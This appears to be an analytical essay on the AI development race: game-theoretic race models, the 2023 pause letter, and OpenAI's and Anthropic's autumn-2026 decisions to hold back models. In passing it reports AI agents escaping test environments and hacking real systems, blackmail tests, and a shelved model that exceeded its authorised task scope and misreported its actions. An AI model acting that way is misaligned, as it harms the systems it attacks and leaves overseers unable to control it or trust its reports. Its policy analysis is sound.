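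Earlier projects suggested that six months often wouldn't be enough. DeepMind took at least a year and a half to bring its Go program up to professional standard and at least three years to develop AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. OpenAI needed about two and a half years to reach a professional level in the video game Dota 2, and later more than a year to go from its first convincing results with reasoning models to a public preview. Continual learning is still unsolved. The six-month claim has since come closer to the truth for tasks with checkable results. On ARC-AGI-3, models' scores rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in about six months.

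The essay forecast a "significant probability" of AGI in less than five years, a period that ends in February 2028. It does not define AGI or give a number for "significant", so no outcome can strictly prove the forecast wrong. If "significant" means at least 10 or 20 percent, the forecast looks good. Shane Legg now puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50 percent, and progress has been much faster than most forecasters expected in 2023.

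The evidence about safety was weaker. "AGI in sight" pointed out that chatbots made things up, and that training on human ratings still left them unhelpful and inconsistent. These are largely failures of ability, which tend to become rarer as models improve. Alignment researchers worry more about a capable model that deceives people who can no longer judge its work, and the models of early 2023 provided little evidence about that. Later evidence, such as the blackmail tests and the agents that attacked computer systems unprompted, supports the essay's conclusion better than its own examples did. The essay had a stronger case when it argued that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

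### The reasons people give for racing

Conjecture quoted companies' descriptions of their own goals to show that a race was under way. The start-up Adept, for example, was training a network to use "every software tool and API in the world" and called this the safest path to general intelligence. These statements show that several companies wanted to build AGI, but not that any was cutting its safety effort to get there first. Conjecture also said it knew of no major laboratory that had helped to slow AGI down or shown any public interest in doing so.

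They also listed eight arguments against slowing down that they had repeatedly heard. One was that safety isn't a big problem, and another was that the public would eventually learn from a large accident that it is. A third was that an AGI built sooner would have less computing power available for improving itself or taking over the world. The other five were versions of three claims: that safety research needs stronger models, that someone worse would win, and that slowing down is impossible.

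The claim about stronger models has held up best. In 2023 models could contribute little to alignment research, whereas by 2026 agents built on Claude were beating experienced researchers at reducing failures that a benchmark can measure. But this is a reason to reach a useful level of ability and then stay there for a while, which is difficult in a race. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that AIs doing alignment research would still need enough time for it. If AI makes alignment research ten times as fast but speeds up capability research by the same factor, alignment researchers are no better off relative to the danger. They gain only if the developer shifts some of the AI's labour from capabilities to safety, which is a way of slowing down.

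CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, suspects that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then continue to superintelligence. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Even if research went ten times faster than normal, that would allow less than ten months' worth, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

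The fear that someone worse would win the race probably persuades more people. Scott Alexander answered it in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* by asking who had won the race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. He made the same argument about cars and computers. If AI is like these technologies, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up by copying.

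Alexander allowed two exceptions. If some developers knew how to align AI and others didn't care to, it would be good for the careful ones to reach the dangerous level first. And if an AI could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight, second place would be worth very little. But nobody knew how to align such systems, and an overnight improvement would leave no time to correct the AI, so the winner would probably lose control of it. He objected to people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a decisive one when somebody proposes a delay.

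Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that Alexander's examples had been races after all. One argued that the United States led in cars from about 1900 to the 1960s, through two world wars, and that the Soviet Union gave up designing its own computers in the 1970s and stole Western designs. The reader also thought that a large lead gives a country room to slow down and work on safety, as the United States did with nuclear technology. Others answered that Germany had few trucks in the Second World War because it had less industry and less oil, not because it had lost a technological race. Alexander's conclusion still holds for most technologies, though a lead can clearly matter a great deal before others catch up.

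Alexander's comparison of AI with carmaking may no longer hold. He doubted that AI would improve itself quickly, because computing power was often the limit. AI now seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of perhaps 1.7. That is far from an overnight transformation, but it makes a lead more valuable than it was for a carmaker, because the leader's AI helps to build the next one. By Alexander's own argument, this speedup also makes alignment more urgent.

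Safety regulation may also shrink a lead less than people assume. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander later argued that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, while safety regulation adds at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. If a 2 percent rise in cost meant 2 percent less computing power, the advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.8 times. This is a good answer to people who oppose safety testing because of China, but not to those who fear a year-long pause, which would reduce the lead much more.

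### When two rivals should race

Even a selfish developer may be better off not racing. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, shows this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. The expected payoffs to one player are:

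| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Building is always better if *p* is 0, which makes the game an ordinary arms race, and always worse if *p* is 1. In Grace's middle case, where *p* is 0.5, building alone yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from both players holding back. But if the rival builds, joining in yields −6, which is better than the −10 from holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

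With these payoffs, that middle range runs from 45 to 90 percent. Grace chose the numbers only for illustration, and extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, building alone stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 1 percent. The upper limit stays at 90 percent, because a player who holds back while the rival builds faces the same risk of extinction. So over most of the plausible range of *p*, a rational developer would stop if it were confident that its rivals had stopped. Disagreement about the risk can be as damaging as selfishness, because a developer that thinks the risk is 0.1 percent would build regardless.

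Grace also built a more detailed model in which the rival puts everything into speed, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. With the numbers she chose, the better choice is to put all one's effort into safety and let the rival win, even though the first two assumptions seem to clearly favor racing. She claims little for these models except that the answer is sensitive to details most people never estimate.

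She answers the claim that slowing down is impossible by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. These cases show that economic pressure does not always prevent restraint. They are weaker evidence that AI can be slowed, because few involved companies that were already earning tens of billions of dollars a year from the technology.

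### How a lead turns into safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how much safety competitors would give up in a race to build AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

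Suppose there are two teams who know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower then compares two options:

- If it overtakes, it succeeds with probability *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

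Overtaking is the better option when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*, without being overtaken.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of 0.4. Winning that way would be worth 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for letting the leader win. The follower never has to carry out this threat, because the leader gives up the extra safety in advance and wins.

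Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities teams might have. The table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row. So does telling the teams about capabilities, compared with telling them nothing, because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to take a risk to win. But in this example the danger is greater when each team knows only its own capability than when it knows everyone's, so Armstrong and colleagues simplify a little when they say that the danger increases the more the teams know. They acknowledge such exceptions later. To reduce the danger,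 they suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and encouraging groups to merge.

### What belief in scale changes

Belief in scale should increase the number of teams racing to build AGI. A company with money but no special insight would have little reason to enter if AGI required an unknown discovery. If it believes that known designs and more computing power are enough, it can enter by buying chips and hiring people who know the methods. Belief in scale also makes progress easier to judge, since competitors can estimate it from one another's data centres, benchmark scores and scaling laws. It narrows leads too, because rivals can copy a known method faster than they can repeat a discovery.

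In the two-team case, if the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. In the model, a team that abandons every precaution gains one unit of capability. If doing so would save a laboratory a year, a one-month lead is 1/12, or about 0.08, and at the same enmity the leader's safety is only 0.17.

However, the larger the necessary training runs become, the fewer companies can pay for them. If AGI takes a trillion-dollar data centre, there may be fewer competitors than if it takes a clever idea and a single graphics chip, as Byrnes expects. So the race might eventually be smaller if the strict version of the claim about scale is true, even though belief in it attracted more companies at first.

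These percentages are not forecasts, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that they ignored uncertainty about capabilities, differences in enmity between teams, and changes over time. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one participant suggested adding a government regulator. Another point made there is that developers need some kinds of safety anyway to make a system effective in the real world, so not every precaution slows a team down.

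Two other omissions seem more important. The model assumes that a team can make its AGI completely safe by going slowly enough, but nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence, so even a developer with a huge lead might fail. The model also gives the teams no option to stop. At a 60 percent chance of disaster, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If a world without AGI were worth 0.5 to each of them, both would prefer to stop, and the question would be whether they could trust each other to do it.

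### Whether the belief created the race

Almost since OpenAI was founded, critics have accused it of making the danger worse. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* says that the people who first warned about superintelligence wanted alignment work to come before any rush to make AI more powerful. The charge became more specific after GPT-3, when participants in an August 2020 online debate asked whether OpenAI was drawing others into scaling.

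OpenAI's defenders argued that its belief in scale had brought large models forward by a few years at most. Nvidia and Microsoft had already trained models with 8 billion and 17 billion parameters, they said, partly as by-products of other work, and commercial competition would push both companies to go further. Some defenders added that using up the available computing power early would reduce the risk of a sudden jump in progress later.

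The critics answered that many companies could have scaled up much earlier but hadn't, because they lacked conviction. If AGI might be only a decade or two away, a few years are a large part of the time left. They also objected that early scaling makes progress smoother only if the gains diminish before AGI arrives, and that otherwise the developer just reaches AGI sooner.

Later events partly support both sides. Branwen was right for a while to doubt that an arms race would follow. But within two years competitors had built models of GPT-3's size, as the defenders would have expected. OpenAI had already published its results, so we can't tell how long competitors would have taken without them.

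Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had a model ready just before ChatGPT but held it back because the company wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint probably changed who started it more than when it started. The two companies reached the same point at nearly the same time, but their belief in scale had a common origin, since Amodei and several of his co-founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI before they left. The timing therefore doesn't show that the race was inevitable.

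Belief in scale matters less once a product makes money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the race on a handful of largely unregulated companies competing for customers and investors. A company whose customers pay for better models will keep improving them whether or not its managers expect AGI. Most plausibly, belief in scale made the race start earlier, and revenue now keeps it going.

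Conjecture's essay is open to the same criticism. Conjecture wanted to alarm people, but an investor could read the claim that no serious obstacle remains as a reason to invest. Conjecture evidently saw part of this danger, since it asked readers not to name any obstacles.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies safer. He describes a "Race to the Top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using market forces to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

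In the race model, this would mean that safety slows a developer less, because a precaution that attracts good researchers makes up for some of the speed lost to it. Amodei's main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need before its models reached given levels of capability. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies adopted similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that such policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

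The same policy also shows the limits of this mechanism. Its first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. This was the policy's most demanding commitment, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a more flexible arrangement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is close to what the race model would predict. Companies copied the parts of the policy that they could adopt while still moving fast, such as testing and publishing their thresholds, but competition led Anthropic to weaken the part that could have made it fall behind.

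Amodei admits a conflict in the strategy. A leading company has the most influence on the others, but being ahead also speeds up the field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Karpf finds it suspicious that the company asking to set the pace is also the one winning. He thinks the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

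In reply to such criticism, Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, mentions that Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. These decisions are better evidence than statements of principle that Anthropic will sometimes give up money or time for safety, and more of them followed in autumn 2026. But they don't show that it can get its rivals to do the same. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, an argument on Conjecture's list.

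### The 2023 pause letter

A month after Conjecture's essay, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. Kahn (2023) lists Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, among the early signatories.

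The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit the growth of their computing power, and said that point had arrived.

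No major laboratory paused. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, conceded this a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024), writing that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the people behind the letter of "virtue signaling" and told Axios that they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023). Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what models could do at the time.

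The letter did better as publicity. Axios credits it with making people's deep fears about AI normal to voice. Aguirre points to the regulation that followed within a year, including an executive order by President Biden, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the EU's AI Act. It is uncertain how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many people on their own and the EU had been working on its law since 2021.

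Under the race model, the proposed pause would also have left the leader less room for caution. OpenAI was ahead in March 2023, and a limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped it while letting its competitors train until they caught up. After six months, its lead would have been smaller. A longer pause, followed by binding rules, might have justified that loss. But the letter included no way to measure "more powerful" or to check that a laboratory had stopped, and in Grace's game rivals hold back only if each is confident that the others are doing so.

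### The biologists' moratorium

Scientists have paused research in this way before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules that let most of the work resume. Grace includes the moratorium and the guidelines that followed among her examples of restraint.

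Several circumstances probably helped the moratorium hold. Leaders of the field called for it and were postponing their own experiments, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter were asking others to stop. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, which relatively few laboratories could do. Most of these laboratories depended on public grants, so they risked losing their funding as well as their reputations if they ignored their colleagues. There was also hardly any money to be made yet, and the field's first well-known company, Genentech, was not founded until 1976.

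The biologists also had a good idea of what would allow them to resume their work. They could do riskier experiments in sealed laboratories and use weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. AI developers who had paused in 2023 would have had six months to invent equivalent safeguards.

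## OpenAI and Anthropic hold back models, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models, although no law or agreement with rivals required them to. Over the summer, agents built by several AI companies had escaped their test environments and in some cases broken into real computer systems, as Johnson recounts in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

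OpenAI was the first leading laboratory to disclose that it had paused some training over such behaviour. Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

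### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched three models in September, GPT-6 Astra early in the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which follows a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as able to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

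On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, these concerned staying within the authorised scope of a task and reporting the actions taken along the way. The two faults are worse in combination, because the people supervising a long task rely on the agent's reports to find out whether it has overstepped.

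The Guardian reported on September 27 that OpenAI had also halted training of its latest models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for these decisions taken together. The public record does not make clear how long the September halt lasted or what allowed training to resume.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improved model. The company wrote that month that its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases.

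### Anthropic delays its next training run

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, or parameters. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

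Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

Some news reports, including Johnson's, conflated this delay with a separate decision about releases. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei described the release pause as recent, which leaves its timing uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the pause either began after that or had already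 delayed those two models.

The company had also moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models efficiently) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly 12 person-years of work, so the delay could make the next model safer even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

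Finally, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

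Neither company stopped releasing models that autumn, and their competitors were busy too.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| October 12 | Meta | Muse Wonder |
| By October 28 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
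| November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. So OpenAI and Anthropic still led in late November despite being more careful, though Anthropic's training delay had hardly begun.

### How six weeks can shrink to three days

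Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their forecasting model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher.

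Their model simulates a feedback loop in which growing effective compute produces more capable AI, which then speeds up the search for better methods. A late start to one training run does little to this loop, for three reasons:

1. The company keeps getting chips. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, describes the model as assuming that compute grows by about 180 percent a year, whatever else happens. At that rate a company has about 13 percent more of it after six weeks, so the postponed run can be larger.
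2. Researchers keep testing methods in small runs, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.
3. The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers, but only while the model is late. Until then they use the best model they already have.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to study waiting periods. They attribute the modest delays they found to the third of these effects, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest.

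How much research time a lab loses by holding back a model depends heavily on how much better that model would have been at AI research. By a crude calculation, if the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, a lab that goes six weeks without it loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. If the new model would make research 30 percent faster, the loss is nearly 13 days.

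It also depends on assumptions about how quickly AI acquires research judgement. ronbodkin's variant assumes that AI is slow to learn which results have value outside a benchmark, and predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029. If that skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027. The two-to-three-day figure isn't necessarily as uncertain as the date, since it is the difference between two forecasts that share the same assumptions.

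Amodei and Lifland are mostly measuring different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead, and customers may wait six weeks longer for its next model. The same delay could postpone dangerous AI by only a few days. Amodei and Lifland may also disagree about how much of the lost time research can recover. Amodei expects Anthropic to recover much less than the full six weeks, while Lifland estimates that about 94 percent of the delay disappears by the time dangerous capabilities arrive. Both could be right if Anthropic recovers most of the time after it finishes the next model.

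A six-week delay seems less harmful to the US position against China than Amodei suggests. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a few months' lead in research matters less.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a much larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over more and more of the research. It would then postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike the one-time training delay, the wait applies to every new frontier model, so each model starts helping with research later and its successors arrive later too. elifland and romeo (2026) call this kind of rule a deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, because it requires a company to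 do its research with models of at least a certain age.

Gould and Bostock calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström does a simpler calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to an AI nobody can stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. The second assumption is generous to Anthropic, because research would continue during the waits, yet they still add up to only 84 days. Häggström says the offer "very nearly makes me speechless" and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether.

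### Resignations and protests

Some of the strongest criticism came from former employees of the two companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs.

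If many people took Bengio's advice, the companies would find it harder to recruit and to present themselves as careful. They would also have fewer employees who could object to a release or tell the public about one. When Robinson left, for example, OpenAI lost the person in charge of explaining its safety work to outsiders.

Some worried employees have stayed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but considers current models low-risk, so his fear is mainly about unreleased models. According to elifland and romeo, he has argued for slowing AI by blocking companies' internal use of new models. Keeping a model from customers does not reduce this risk much if the company's own researchers are using it to build the next one.

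The protests reached Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that more than 100 people gathered outside to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that Coxon spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Amodei answered calls for a halt by repeating his worry about authoritarian states and citing AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop".

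The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and thinks Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence by staying ahead.

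A defender of Anthropic argued against stopping alone in the LessWrong comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The commenter reasoned that stopping would be a bad bet if Anthropic thought AI had an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic got there first and a 60 percent chance if a rival did. The argument is valid, but it depends on a company's judgement of its own virtues, and each rival could make the same calculation in its own favour. It also assumes that rivals would ignore Anthropic's decision to stop.

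In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to learn whether others would follow if one company paused. The company stops its frontier training on its own terms and moves staff to alignment and products. If no one else pauses in response, it starts training again, so it risks only a limited part of its lead. Anthropic's delay resembles this plan, but it covers only one pretraining run, and its length depends on Anthropic's own progress.

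### OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI evidently had some standard for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model failed it. It is hard to tell whether the company set that standard before it saw the results, as a responsible developer should. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which suggests the standard was that a new model must be no worse than the last. That would be a weak standard, since it would allow whatever tendency to overstep GPT-6 Astra already had.

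OpenAI disclosed what the shelved model got wrong, which it could have kept quiet. But it does not seem to have published a passing mark for the two evaluations alongside the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or only reduced it enough to launch.

Cancelling a major launch a few weeks beforehand was against OpenAI's interest, at least in the short run. But it is limited evidence of restraint, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. The halts in training may be better evidence, since they slow the company's own progress, but how much better depends on how long they lasted.

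Outside checking is the weakest part of OpenAI's record. Jackson agrees with the decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI's announcement covered only the model's release, and there seems to be no public statement about whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in their research.

### Anthropic's conduct

Anthropic's 14-day wait is clear enough that anyone with access to the company's records could tell if it broke the promise. The condition for ending the training delay is much vaguer. Amodei will extend the delay if Anthropic is not "satisfied" with its progress, but he has not said publicly what progress would be enough. The release pause is similarly vague because it ends when the misuse classifiers reach a standard that Anthropic itself considers adequate. The security criteria for the teams Anthropic reassigned in the summer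 were better, at least in form.

Evidence that Anthropic has met its conditions for training isn't due until January. If Anthropic then begins the run without explaining what has changed in its security and alignment, the delay will look more like a fixed six-week postponement than a safety requirement.

It is hard to know how much of a sacrifice the delay is. One commenter on LessWrong suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. The November 9 releases are consistent with that, but they don't show that the delay fits within a normal gap between releases. Investors were not alarmed. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, though rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic may also have affected the price. Moving more than 100 people away from building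 models is harder to explain as merely convenient.

Anthropic has done more to let outsiders check its behaviour than OpenAI is publicly known to have done. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. They may be able to see when pretraining starts and whether researchers observe the 14-day wait, though it isn't clear how much they are allowed to publish. METR has already published one finding that is awkward for Anthropic, that the company's pace had doubled. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, and no law prevents the company from withdrawing it.

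## Proposals for limits that bind every lab

A laboratory that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so during 2026 people inside and outside the companies proposed limits for all of them. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal. The signers knew the work first-hand, but few of them could decide which models their employers trained.

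Calls for limits grew more urgent in November. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that METR's estimate that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled frightened many people in the field, and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Anthropic model alarmed them further. By the end of the month, the leaders of both companies had published plans for the whole industry.

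### What each plan would limit

In September Amodei had proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", though Amodei did not give a number for these limits. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

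In his November essay, Amodei turns part of this into an outline for a US law. He names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to the details Lifland quotes, a developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply.

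The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve its successors. An agency could lengthen it. As worded, the rule would let the company sell the model or use it for safety research during the wait. Lifland projects that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His projection assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

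Altman and Brockman's post "People must remain in control of the future", published on November 30, proposes limits on capability itself. Labs would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the post doesn't specify the level of that limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. Until somebody supplies those details, a lab could endorse the plan without changing anything it does.

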